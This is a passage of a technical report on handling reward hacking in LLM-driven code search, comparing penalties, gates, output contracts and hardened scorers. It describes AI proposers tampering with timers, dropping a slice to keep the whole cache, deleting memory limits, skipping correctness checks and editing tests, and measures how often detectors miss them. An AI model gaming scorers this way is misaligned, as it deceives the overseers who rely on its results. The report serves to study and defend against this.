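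The search keeps several harnesses at once, each the best found so far for a different balance between the two objectives. To compare harnesses, it measures how far each falls short of the highest value yet seen on each objective, then weights the two shortfalls. Under the Tchebycheff rule, the better harness is the one whose larger weighted shortfall is smaller.

Suppose the best values so far are 80 per cent for function and 90 per cent for security, and the two count equally. Harness A reaches 80 and 64, while harness B reaches 70 and 70. An ordinary weighted sum would choose A because its average is higher, at 72 against 70. The Tchebycheff rule chooses B because its worst shortfall is 20 points, while A's is 26. Under that rule, a harness can't make up for neglected security by doing well on function.

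Averaged over three runs, the share of code that was both working and secure rose from 46.7 per cent with the original harness to 76.7 per cent on the 30 tasks used for the search, and from 36.7 to 66.7 per cent on 30 other tasks with types of crash absent from the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine, run with both objectives combined into one reward, gained 20 points in security on the search tasks and none on the unfamiliar ones. Some of its descendants treated every task as if it contained the kind of memory error common in the search set. But the two systems differ in much more than how they combine objectives, so this comparison provides little evidence about penalties by themselves.

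A more controlled experiment changed only the rule for accepting a new harness. The Tchebycheff rule reached 76.7 per cent, a weighted sum 70.0 per cent and a hard constraint 60.0 per cent. The weighted sum in effect penalises insecure code, so here a penalty outperformed a hard constraint. *Harmony Harness* argues that this is because a hard constraint rejects everything below the threshold but gives no incentive to improve above it.

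That result supports grading, but there were only 30 tasks, so the 10-point gap between the weighted sum and the hard constraint amounts to three tasks. The Tchebycheff rule also reached only 63.3 per cent without two other components of the system, and the researchers attribute their lead to the combination. They also check, before scoring a new harness, that it loads, passes its own self-tests and has not deleted any of them. A harness that fails gets one attempt at repair, and if it fails again they reject it without scoring it.

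The false perfect score described at the start of this report came from a variant of the same system. In that variant, the proposer could read the grader's raw error output, and the search accepted any new harness whose functional pass rate did not fall. The researchers had protected the scoring files throughout, so the search had not edited them.

This variant's acceptance rule ignored security, so its failure doesn't show that a separate security objective is useless. But it does show that any graded penalty can rest on a wrong score, since the security score was wrong even though it came from running real attacks. A larger penalty wouldn't have helped, just as it wouldn't have helped with the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers. *Harmony Harness* concludes that every acceptance rule, including its own, needs checking on tasks kept out of the search.

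### Which violations suit a graded penalty

The classical results depend on being able to measure the amount of violation and to evaluate an infeasible candidate safely. Numerical problems usually meet both conditions automatically. In the welded-beam problem, a candidate is a list of four numbers, and an equation gives the stress on the beam. Calculating the stress for a beam that would snap is safe, and the candidate can't change the equation used to evaluate it.

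Failing tests meet both conditions if the candidate runs in a sandbox. Excess memory use also meets them if the designer sets the enforced cap above the limit in the rule. If the rule allows 500 megabytes and the operating system stops the program at 2,000, the scorer can measure an overshoot of 40 or 400 megabytes without endangering the machine. The same approach works for excess running time. For these violations, the older literature's case for a graded penalty still applies well.

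Tampering fails both conditions, because running the candidate does the damage and there is no useful measure of how much it has tampered. Measuring how far the timer hack slows the clock doesn't help, since reducing that amount step by step leads back to the baseline, not to a faster sort. If a candidate combines the hack with a better algorithm, the designer can delete the offending line and score what remains. This is called *repair* in evolutionary computation, and it keeps the better algorithm without crediting the false score.

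Methods that make good use of violating candidates with accurate scores can do harm when a score is false. Under stochastic ranking with P at 0.45, the timer hack would win 45 per cent of its comparisons with the faster sort, because those comparisons use only the scores and 1,000 beats 2. Under Coit and Smith's adaptive penalty, the timer hack would widen the gap between the best score and the best feasible score to 998, and the penalty for every other violation would grow with it. The half-finished refactor could lose hundreds of points because of a hack in an unrelated candidate. Coello Coello warns that a large gap can inflate the penalty for the whole population. Coit and Smith replied that this seldom happens in practice, but they were not dealing with candidates that could falsify their own scores.

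Some violations are harder to classify. A sorting function that calls a banned library may be safe to run, and its speed is real. The scorer could count the remaining calls and rank a candidate that has replaced three of the four above one that has replaced none. Edits outside the editable region are also easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of the harm. In the search for memory-management rules described earlier, five missing characters were enough to produce a false top score.

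Google Cloud draws a similar line: the document that recommends partial credit for failed tests recommends a flat, very low score for reward hacking.

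## The case for hardening the scorer and narrowing what may be edited

Gates and penalties both need a detector, and some violations look like ordinary code. The sorting candidate that removes duplicates passes every check in a careful gate and receives no penalty, because nothing flags it. Supporters of hardening would fix the scorer instead. The scorer can sort the test list with trusted code and compare the two results element by element. The candidate then fails, as does any other program that returns the wrong list, whether or not the designer foresaw the trick.

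Weak sorting checks are an old problem. *EvilGenie* recounts a case that Westley Weimer described in 2013. GenProg, a system that evolved programs, had to sort a list and returned an empty one. The checker tested only whether the output was in order, which an empty list always is.

A better scorer doesn't help if the candidate can rewrite it, so supporters of hardening also want a small editable region. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of reward hacking during training, gave a model write access to its own tests to observe it cheating. It notes that restricting those permissions is generally simpler than intervening in the model's internals.

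### What no check of the text can decide

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what any gate can do. According to the theorem, no procedure can read an arbitrary program and always correctly answer a question about its behaviour, unless the answer is the same for every program. For example, no gate can always tell from reading a program whether it will ever replace the clock. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `exec`, which a simple search can answer.

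No checker can tell from the text of every program whether it will ever replace the clock. For any program P that leaves the clock alone, we can write a new program that runs P and then replaces the clock. The new program replaces the clock exactly when P finishes, so if a perfect checker existed, we could use it to find out whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

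Useful checks are still possible, because a check can be designed to err only by rejecting safe code. The allow-list for the sorting search rejects any candidate whose code contains the means to replace the clock, whether or not it would do so. This excludes some harmless programs, but the check never misses a violation that its rules cover.

The second way to avoid the theorem is to run the program for a limited time. If the designer watches a candidate's ten-minute run on one test list, they can tell whether it replaces the clock during that run. A hardened scorer depends on checks of this sort, but their results hold only for the inputs tried, and some properties are hard to establish that way. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried automated search on ten problems in computer systems. They consider arbitrary rewrites of database query plans a poor fit for such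 a search because checking that two plans always return the same results is generally undecidable.

In practice, the obstacle is usually that nobody knows beforehand what to look for, rather than Rice's theorem. A programmer could easily have written a check for most of the hacks in this report after seeing them.

### Five missing characters

CacheCraft, which Poudel and colleagues built on OpenEvolve, searches for better ways to manage a language model's memory. As a model processes a prompt, it stores some numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). With a long prompt, this store, called the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. In a CacheCraft candidate, one function scores every token and another returns the positions of the tokens to keep.

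In the final comparison, the candidate had to discard 88 per cent of the cache, which left about 491 tokens from a 4,096-token prompt. The scorer then tested the model on RULER, a benchmark of 13 long-prompt tasks. The model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded.

A single line of code, `np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`, selected the tokens, where k is the number to keep. `argpartition` orders the positions so that the k with the highest scores come last, and the slice `[-k:]` takes those k. Without the slice, the line returns every position, and the model keeps its whole cache.

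Two of four 500-iteration runs ended with the slice missing. Both reported 95.6, which Poudel and colleagues found suspiciously close to the uncompressed score. They inspected the tokens and found that both programs kept all of them. With the slice restored, one program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. A hand-designed method called ChunkKV scored 69.2, and CacheCraft's best legitimate program scored 84.6. The hack had given the same score to two programs that were 41 points apart, so selection could not favour the better one.

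### Output contracts

Poudel and colleagues responded by adding an *output contract*, a set of conditions that a candidate's output must meet before the scorer measures its quality. If a candidate selects tokens individually, it must return exactly as many positions as the budget allows, with no repeats and none outside the prompt. The scorer checks this at every stage of testing.

A candidate that breaks the contract counts as "invalid output", not as low quality. The check rejects the candidate after it has run but before it receives a quality score, which is later than a gate would reject it. The check doesn't need to identify the hack, because it would catch a program that returned too many positions by any route.

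The designer could have used a graded penalty here, since the surplus tokens are easy to count and running the candidate is safe. But keeping more tokens also raises the score, which offsets some of the penalty. After a 20-point deduction, the program that kept everything would still score 75.6, beating the 68.2 of the version that followed the rules. Treating the output as invalid avoids having to work out how many points the extra tokens add.

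The contract is looser for programs that keep or discard whole blocks of tokens, because whole blocks rarely add up to the exact budget. These programs must return at least one position, with no repeats and none out of range, and the same number of positions for every prompt in a batch. A program that kept everything would meet all these conditions, so for these programs the contract alone stops the original hack only if the candidate can't change the code that decides how many blocks to keep. Poudel and colleagues propose an additional check for outputs that cover the whole prompt.

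Cheng and colleagues repaired a scorer in much the same way. One of their searches looked for a way to spread work evenly across graphics chips running a model made of many "experts", sub-networks that each handle part of the input. One candidate balanced the work very well by giving 97 per cent of the experts a weight of zero, so the researchers then required at least one copy of every expert.

### An editable region that existed only in the comments

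For later runs, Poudel and colleagues narrowed the editable region to the expression that scores tokens. They left the function containing the slice outside the markers and added a note explaining what the markers protected. But OpenEvolve didn't enforce the markers (see the discussion of gates), so they didn't prevent edits outside the region.

The researchers started three runs of 1,500 iterations, and only one finished. In that run, edits twice changed code outside the marked region. An early edit cut a data structure there from 22 fields to 5. The other removed the slice again, and the resulting program scored 95.6. The search discarded the legitimate program it displaced, which had scored 90.7 on the same stage of testing.

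Checking the number of positions returned would have stopped the missing slice both times it appeared. Enforcing the markers would have stopped it only the later time, because in the earlier runs the proposer was allowed to edit that line. An enforced region is still worth having because it protects code whose effects no output check measures.

Poudel and colleagues estimate that enforcing the boundary would take about ten lines of code. When the proposer supplies a passage to find and replace, the system would reject the edit if the first match lay outside the editable region. They would also add a sentence about the markers to the prompt. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that already enforces the boundary by checking that each proposal leaves the protected code untouched. If a proposal is invalid, the system explains what went wrong and asks for another.

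Hiding the protected code would also help, since a search-and-replace edit has to quote the passage it changes. CacheCraft's prompts contained the whole parent program. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve's prompts leave out the code around the editable region by default, though customers can include it.

Restricting what a program can read while it runs is just as important when the answers are stored nearby. *Evo-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can improve the software that surrounds another model. The improving model may read the expected answers and validation scores to diagnose failures. But the software it writes runs as a fixed copy in a fresh workspace and receives the tasks without the answers or scoring fields.

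### Whole-file rewrites and limited edits

A proposer can return either a limited edit or a complete new file. Cheng and colleagues report that complete rewrites made reward hacking significantly more frequent and harder to spot. They give no rates for either format, so their evidence consists of individual cases.

In a search for ways to place language models on graphics chips, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In another search, for cheap routes for copying data between cloud regions, the proposer was supposed to change only the path-finding function. Full rewrites let it leave out some of the data, which cut costs by 90 per cent. A legitimate solution cut them by 31.1 per cent compared with sending the data separately to each destination.

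Protection comes mainly from enforcing the boundary around protected code, whichever edit format the proposer uses. Cheng and colleagues argue that limited edits are safer because the designer can put code such as the memory limit outside the editable region. But CacheCraft's proposer used limited edits in OpenEvolve, one of the frameworks Cheng and colleagues used, and still changed protected code. ShinkaEvolve allows complete rewrites and automatically checks that the protected blocks are unchanged.

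Limited edits may still reduce the risk, since a proposer that changes fewer lines has fewer chances to change the wrong one. Cheng and colleagues advise starting with limited edits and moving to full rewrites only when the search needs bigger structural changes. Before allowing full rewrites, the designer should remove any code that the search doesn't need to evolve.

### How well detectors do

Hardening would be less important if detectors were nearly perfect. *EvilGenie* compares three detectors on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked in a folder where they could edit the tests and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30 per cent of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

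- *Held-out tests* flag a program that passes all the visible tests but fails a hidden one.
- *A language-model judge* reads the problem and the final code, and decides whether the program is cheating.
- *Edit detection* flags any change to the test files, including deletion.

The table counts a submission as a hack only if the human reviewers agreed. The judge's results cover only the OpenAI and Anthropic agents, while the other rows cover all three. The totals for held-out tests and edit detection are sums of the published results for each agent.

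| Detector | Hacks flagged | Honest programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 7 of 14 | 4 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 10 of 12 | 3 of 296 |
| Edit detection | 1 of 14 | 5 or 6 |

Held-out tests missed four hacks because the programs passed those tests too, and another three because the programs failed even the visible tests. The second kind of miss matters less in a code search because a failing candidate scores badly anyway. The honest programs that the held-out tests flagged were too slow or missed an unusual case. The tests also flagged three *heuristic* solutions, which exploit patterns in the test data without solving the general problem. *EvilGenie* puts heuristic solutions in a separate category, and three more from the Anthropic agent passed every held-out test.

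Edit detection did worst. The Google agent deleted the testing script after its programs had passed, apparently from a habit of tidying up. The paper gives the number of deletions as six in one place and five in another, and in every case the submitted program was correct. Edit detection caught only one real hack, in which the Google agent altered the script before its last test run, though the program it submitted was again correct. The method can't detect an answer hard-coded into the program, which was by far the most common hack.

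The judge was the best of the three. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, GPT-5 missed no hacks and flagged one honest program. Its only two misses were on a problem with an incorrect test case. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, missed 6 of the 12 hacks. These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the researchers reviewed the flagged submissions by hand but only spot-checked the rest.

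Contest programs are also short and self-contained. *EvilGenie* cites results from METR's more complex tasks, where GPT-5 missed the same share of hacks as on contest programs, 16.7 per cent, but wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of honest work instead of 1 per cent. On another benchmark, judges did substantially worse on changes to large software projects than on contest problems. Text in the code can also mislead a judge, which *EvilGenie* considers less of a problem for held-out tests.

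A miss rate of one in six is a serious problem in a code search because the search makes so many attempts. If a run produces 20 hacks and each has an independent one-in-six chance of escaping detection, the chance of catching all 20 is under 3 per cent. Real misses probably cluster around particular tricks, as GPT-5's did. A clean run is then more likely if the proposer never finds such a trick, but once it finds one, it can reuse it.

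### Barring exploits after scoring

Vesper, built by Ishibashi and colleagues, uses its judge after scoring to keep suspected exploits out of the pool of parents. The judge always runs on the cheaper of the two models they tested.

The researchers tested the circle-packing problem with and without the detector. They also varied whether the proposing agents could consult a database of earlier attempts. Each setting had a budget of 40 million tokens. The table gives the better score from two runs and the average number of candidates per run, after excluding any score above 3.

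| Model and database | Best score, detection on | Best score, detection off | Candidates, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, with database | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 568 / 742 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, without | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 338 / 452 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, with database | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 87 / 90 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, without | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 101 / 110 |

Once the impossible scores are excluded, Ishibashi and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that detection improved the more capable model's results. Detection tied in one comparison and did worse in the other three. Inspecting candidates uses tokens, so the searches with detection tried fewer programs, and the experiment can't separate the effect of trying fewer programs from the benefit of removing hacks. With only two runs per setting, the small differences could also be due to chance.

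The detector flagged 16.6 per cent of the more capable model's candidates when the agents could see the database and 7.8 per cent when they couldn't. It flagged none from the cheaper model. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that detection becomes more necessary as models improve, which is plausible. But they didn't measure the detector's accuracy, so some of the flagged candidates may have been legitimate, and it may have missed some hacks with believable scores.

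On this problem, hardening the scorer with a one-line check could have replaced some of the judge's work. The circles don't overlap and all fit inside a square of area 1, so their total area can't exceed 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. Setting 26πr² = 1 gives a radius of about 0.1106 and a sum of about 2.877. Any candidate reporting more than that has a false score, including those that reported over 10 billion. The check would have rejected them during the search without any agent reading the code. It wouldn't catch a false score of 2.7, so the scorer would also need to recompute the sum and check for overlaps itself.

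### Repairs that come after the hack

Supporters of gates reply that designers usually harden a scorer only after a hack has got through. Poudel and colleagues caught the missing slice because the score of 95.6 was nearly perfect. If a program had instead kept twice as many tokens as permitted, its score would probably have been lower and more believable, and they might have published it as a discovery.

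Repairing the scorer late also wastes computing time. The two runs with the missing slice had used a total of 1,000 iterations, and after correction neither program beat ChunkKV. The longer runs took about seven days each on a single chip, and the researchers had no time to restart the two that stalled. Once a hack has entered the pool, the designer has to fix the scorer and also rescore or discard the hack's descendants.

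Lists of forbidden names have the same weakness, because people compile them from hacks they already know about. An output contract can instead come from the task definition. CacheCraft's task specified the number of tokens to keep, so the researchers could have checked it before the first run. They advise checking the shape, number and range of a candidate's outputs directly, rather than relying on the final score to reveal a problem. But they overlooked a condition central to their own task, and a designer cannot know when a contract is complete.

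*Evo-Bench* therefore keeps a detector even though it strictly separates workspaces. A language model audits the full record of every run, because the researchers found that pattern matching alone could not reliably detect attempts to bypass a safeguard on retrieving information.

### What a small region leaves out

Supporters of penalties also object that an editable region small enough to keep edits away from the scorer may be too small to contain the best solution. Pelleriti and colleagues analysed 121 runs on 16 tasks and had a language model classify the edits. The edits that most often raised the score changed the program's architecture, improved its efficiency or brought in outside code, but most of the search effort went into adjusting numerical settings and making small local refinements. A narrow region makes architectural changes harder and may rule out outside code altogether,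 though designers sometimes want to forbid outside code anyway.

Newer systems have also moved towards larger editable regions. The University of Virginia's *Module*, a course page on coding agents, compares AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system. FunSearch evolves one function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can work on hundreds of lines across a codebase. AlphaEvolve also uses stronger models and much longer evaluations, so the comparison can't show how much the larger region contributed.

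CacheCraft supplies some evidence from a single project, where most of the progress came from people changing what the search could work with. Its early versions gave the proposer five signals for judging a token's importance, and their scores levelled off at 83.6 even with only 12 per cent of the cache discarded. After the researchers replaced those signals with a different set, the new starting program scored about 91.2 with 83 per cent discarded, and evolution added only about 0.2.

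Giving the proposer more options didn't always help, though. In five later runs, it could use 17 signals, including the ones the best program relied on, but the programs it produced never used those. When the researchers narrowed the editable region to the scoring expression and listed the new signals as required inputs, a single run reached 90.1 using one of them. The narrower region may have focused the search, or it may have been enough for the signal names to appear in the code being edited.

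Cheng and colleagues evolved a team of language-model agents that write software, and tried three limits on what the search could change. The starting team succeeded on 40 per cent of the tasks. When the search could change the agents' definitions and how they communicated, success rose to 47 per cent, and when it could also add new steps for checking the work, to 53 per cent. Then the researchers let it change the number and types of agents. The score penalised failures in checking, so the search removed the agent that did the checking, and success fell to 30 per cent. More freedom helped until the search could change the part of the program that the score depended on. The researchers could have protected the checking agent and still let the search rearrange the others.

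## How large a penalty has to be

In a search that keeps its highest scorers, a penalty matters only if it changes which candidates rank highest. After a 900-point penalty, the timer hack still outscores the faster sort, 100 to 2.

Suppose the detector has flagged a hack, and the best honest candidate breaks no rule and so loses nothing. The honest candidate wins if

honest score > hack's score − weight × violation

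which is the same as

weight × violation > hack's score − honest score

The penalty has to exceed the hack's lead in score, which is 998 points for the timer hack over the faster sort. A designer who sets the penalty before the run therefore has to guess the largest lead any hack will have.

### The weight at which two candidates swap places

Runarsson and Yao worked out this condition for whole populations before proposing stochastic ranking as a way to avoid choosing a weight. For two candidates next to each other in the ranking, they define a *critical penalty coefficient*, the weight at which the two swap places:

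critical weight = difference in score ÷ difference in violation

Suppose the sorting search bans an outside library and measures the violation by the number of calls to it. The table shows four programs and their penalised scores at three weights.

| Program | Banned calls | Raw score | Weight 0.9 | Weight 1.6 | Weight 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-call sort | 4 | 7 | 3.4 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| One-call sort | 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
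| Faster sort | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The one-call sort leads the faster sort by one point and makes one more banned call, so their critical weight is 1. Any weight below 1 leaves all four programs in the order of their raw scores, which Runarsson and Yao call *underpenalisation*. Above 2, both programs that break the rules rank below the baseline, and their position depends only on their violations. This is *overpenalisation*.

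When the weight is between 1 and 2, both scores and violations affect the ranking. The faster sort ranks first once the weight exceeds 1.25, and the minimum penalty rule would set the weight just above that. At 1.6, the search can keep building on the one-call sort because it still ranks above the baseline.

These limits depend on which candidates are in the population, and Runarsson and Yao point out that they can change from one generation to the next. If the timer hack is added and counted as one violation, with the same weight as a banned call, that weight must exceed 998 before the faster sort wins. At 998.5, the one-call sort scores −995.5, while the timer hack scores 1.5 and still beats the baseline. The search is then likely to build on only one rule-breaker, the timer hack, which has nothing worth keeping. Tampering therefore needs its own penalty, separate from the one for banned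 calls.

Some methods start with a low penalty weight and raise it during the run. According to Runarsson and Yao, this works well when the best answer without the rules is close to the best answer with them. Otherwise the low early weight leads the search away from the best answer that follows the rules. In a search for fast code, the best answer without the rules is a program that stops the timer, which doesn't help the search find a good sorting algorithm. By the time the weight rises, programs that tamper with the timer and their descendants may fill the pool.

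### When scores stay between 0 and 1

Choosing a penalty is much easier if scores have known limits. If the score is the share of tests passed, it lies between 0 and 1, so no flagged candidate can outscore a feasible one by more than 1. Any penalty above 1 therefore puts every flagged candidate below every feasible one.

With a graded penalty, the required weight depends on the smallest possible violation. If a candidate can break a rule by as little as 0.01, the weight must exceed 100. It is simpler to subtract a flat 1.1 from every flagged candidate's score, plus a graded amount that keeps the flagged candidates in order of severity. *A runtime analysis of evolutionary algorithms for constrained optimization problems* (Zhou and He) shows that comparing penalised scores can be equivalent to ranking feasible candidates first if the penalty coefficient is chosen properly.

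Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* uses the same arithmetic to break ties. For a program that plays a game, it suggests this score:

matches won + w × (points scored ÷ points possible)

The fraction can't exceed 1, so if w is below 1, no number of points can outweigh one more win.

With a large enough penalty, selection works almost as it does under rejection, but the flagged candidates have still run.

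Flagged candidates can also become parents when feasible ones are scarce. Suppose a pool of five holds two feasible candidates and three flagged ones. Under Ishibashi and colleagues' settings, each flagged candidate would be the parent in 7.5 per cent of draws, for a total of 22.5 per cent. A gate would have kept them out of the pool. Increasing the penalty from 2 to 2 million makes no difference, because it doesn't change the ranking.

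### When scores have no upper limit

A speed-up has no upper limit because the measured time can get as close to zero as the clock allows. A sort that really takes 2 seconds scores 5. If a tampered timer reads one microsecond, the score is 10 million, and a penalty of 1,000 still leaves 9,999,000. A penalty of 20 million would outweigh that score, but not the 10 billion that another candidate would score if its timer read one nanosecond.

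Google Cloud's advice to raise the penalty's weight substantially can therefore work for a forbidden library, which speeds up a program by a limited amount, but it can't be relied on against a false clock. Google Cloud also warns that an unbounded measure will dominate a bounded one if the scorer adds them, and recommends dividing each measure by its baseline value so that they all start at 1. This makes the starting values comparable but doesn't limit how high a measure can rise afterwards. The sorting score is already a ratio to the baseline, and it can still reach 10 million.

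#### Subtracting from infinity

If the tampered clock stops completely, the measured time is zero. Python normally raises an error when a program divides by zero, but NumPy, its most widely used numerical library, gives a warning and returns infinity. In floating-point arithmetic, the standard way for computers to handle fractions and very large numbers, infinity minus any finite number is still infinity:

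```
float("inf") - 1e12     # gives inf
1e30 - 1e12 == 1e30     # gives True
```

The second line shows that a penalty can have no effect even when the score is finite. A standard floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, so near 1e30, neighbouring representable numbers are about 140 trillion apart. Subtracting one trillion covers less than half that gap, so the result rounds back to the original score.

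An infinite penalty doesn't work either. Infinity minus infinity gives NaN, short for "not a number". Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so sorting the candidates by score could leave the hack anywhere in the ranking.

Replacing an unsafe change's score, instead of subtracting a penalty from it, avoids these problems. Google Cloud's −1e12 works if the scorer records it as the score, but subtracting 1e12 from an infinite score leaves it infinite.

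A cap on the speed-up also works if the scorer applies it before the penalty. For example, the scorer could count any speed-up above 100 as 100, then subtract 101 from flagged candidates. Flagged candidates would then score at most −1, while every legitimate sort scores above zero. If the best legitimate programs exceed a speed-up of 100, though, they will tie and the search can't rank them.

#### A score based on the hardware's limit

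*SOL-ExecBench* avoids an arbitrary cap by estimating the shortest time in which the chip could do the work. It scores a program by how far it closes the gap between a baseline and that limit:

score = (baseline − limit) ÷ ((measured time − limit) + (baseline − limit))

If the baseline is 100 milliseconds and the limit is 50, a program that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores about 0.67, and one that takes 50 scores 1. A program that fails the correctness checks scores zero no matter how fast it is.

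The score stays between 0 and 1 only if the measured time is at or above the limit. A tampered timer that reads 25 milliseconds gives a score of 2, and one that reads zero makes the scorer divide by zero. In this benchmark, any time below the limit is a reason to inspect the program for reward hacking and to check the limit itself. The limit may be wrong because it is estimated only from the shapes of the data, so a legitimate program could beat it by exploiting repeated values.

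### Sakana AI's implausible speed-ups

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, published results from a code search that had gone wrong in this way. The search generated *kernels*, routines that run on graphics chips, to replace operations in the machine-learning library PyTorch. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks and speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations.

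The prompts showed the language model up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest. A kernel with a falsely short time would therefore come last, and the model would treat it as the best example.

After an outside user helped test the kernels, the Sakana AI team acknowledged that the search had found a memory exploit in the scoring code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The team wrote in its paper that this happened in "a small percentage of cases". In a statement quoted by Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologised and promised a revised paper.

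No penalty for wrong answers could have stopped that exploit, because the check never examined the answers.

The team has since rebuilt its benchmark. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer version of the search on 200 of the original tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13×. When they excluded tasks with design flaws, the average fell to 1.49×. The new benchmark tests each kernel with several inputs and starting states, and times it in more than one way. The best speed-up on its tasks for forward passes (running a model rather than training it) was about 2.5×.

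The paper prints two of the misleading kernels from the old tasks, and neither tampers with anything. One multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which only requires multiplying each row by a single number. It was 51 times as fast as PyTorch because the benchmark's reference program used a wasteful method. The other was 124 times as fast. Its task applied softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1, to a list of one number. The answer is always 1, so the kernel used a constant. Both kernels give the right answers for their tasks, so a tampering detector would have nothing to flag, and the designer has to fix the tasks instead.

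Kernel searches still produce false speed-ups. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports early runs with apparent gains of more than 1,000 times, in which the kernel computed its answer once and then returned the stored copy whenever the scorer timed it. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found physically impossible scores in live competitions where the scoring code was public (*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*).

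*Agentic Kernel Optimization* responded by putting rules against hacking in every agent's first prompt. This may not be enough. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) repeated four experiments with similar instructions added. The number of attempts flagged as hacks fell in two of them and rose in the other two, in one case from 50 to 95.

### Hacks that the detector misses

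The calculations so far apply only when the detector flags the hack. A missed hack passes a gate and incurs no penalty, whatever the weight.

Let *h* be the share of candidates that are hacks, *d* the detection rate and *n* the number of candidates. The chance that a given candidate is an undetected hack is h × (1 − d), so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − h × (1 − d))ⁿ

If 1 per cent of candidates are hacks and the detector catches 95 per cent of them, each candidate has a 0.05 per cent chance of being an undetected hack. Over 5,000 candidates, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent. On average, 2.5 hacks get through.

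| Detection rate | 500 candidates | 5,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22% | 92% |
| 99% | 5% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 5% |

One per cent may also be too low for *h*. In one experiment with GPT-5.2 in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, the researchers excluded 306 attempts out of a budget of 2,360, or 13 per cent. Some of those only called existing library code, which the experiment's rules didn't count as writing a kernel.

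#### Why hacks are not independent

The formula assumes that candidates are independent, so that one hack doesn't make another more likely and missing one doesn't make the detector more likely to miss the next. Neither assumption holds in a search that builds on its own earlier results. The same researchers found that once an agent had used an exploit, its later attempts tended to inherit it. They labelled the attempts after the runs had finished, so nothing stopped exploits from carrying over. A gate or penalty applied during the search would have prevented some of this.

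Suppose the 50 hacks expected in the example come from only five tricks, each used ten times, and the detector either always recognises a trick or never does. If it has a 5 per cent chance of failing on each trick, the chance that at least one hack gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, compared with 92 per cent before. The average number of missed hacks is still 2.5, because each trick the detector fails to recognise lets through all ten of its hacks. The number of missed hacks will grow if an undetected hack becomes its pool's top scorer.

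#### False scores that look believable

Bounding the score doesn't stop an undetected hack from outranking a legitimate program. If the program scores 0.83 and the hack scores 0.99, the hack ranks higher, just as it would with an unbounded score of 10 million.

An implausible score can at least serve as a second way to detect hacks. Google Cloud advises customers to be suspicious of a program that finishes in microseconds, because it has probably hard-coded the answer. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* flagged any kernel that ran more than 10 per cent faster than the estimated hardware limit. This caught few hacks, since most weren't fast enough to exceed that threshold, but hacks still distorted the results. In one experiment with GPT-5.2, the average speed-up was 5.34 across all attempts and 2.85 without the excluded ones.

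The researchers also reviewed kernels from Sakana AI's public archive. For each task, they had a language model examine the fastest kernel that had passed the correctness check, and if it was a hack, they moved on to the next fastest. A designer can check the winners of any search this way, using a more careful detector than would be practical to run on every candidate. This protects the final result but can't recover the time the search spent building on a hack.

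A timer hack can produce a plausible score. If it makes the clock run at half speed, the 10-second baseline appears to take 5 seconds and scores 2, the same as the faster sort. A cap of 100 or a check for impossible times would have no effect on this hack, but isolation would still stop it.

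## Whether the proposer learns from being penalised or rejected

So far, this report has considered only how a penalty changes the ranking, and therefore which candidates become parents. A penalty might also change what the proposer writes next. If the proposer learns from low scores that tampering is penalised, it will produce fewer hacks, and the detector will have fewer chances to miss one. If a gate discards hacks without telling the proposer, the proposer can't learn from the rejections and may keep submitting hacks until one gets through.

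How much this argument is worth depends on whether the proposer can learn from scores at all.

### Fixed and trained proposers

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. In most code searches the weights never change, so the model is a *fixed proposer*. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACEvolve++* that the discoveries from such a search accumulate in the software around the model, and the model receives only those that the system copies into a prompt.

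With a *trained proposer*, the system also updates the model's weights during the search. Yan and colleagues describe two systems that do this, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover. Both systems have the model write a large batch of candidates, often 512, then score the candidates and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to write code like the high scorers.

PACEvolve++ uses a trained model to decide what to try and a stronger, fixed model to write the code. If the fixed model adds a timer hack to a sensible idea, a penalty would teach the trained model to avoid the idea, while the fixed model would learn nothing.

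If the system gives a hack a low score and keeps it in the batch, the training update makes the proposer less likely to write similar code. If the system removes the hack from the batch instead, the hack has no effect on the proposer's weights.

### Training a small model on problems with a loophole

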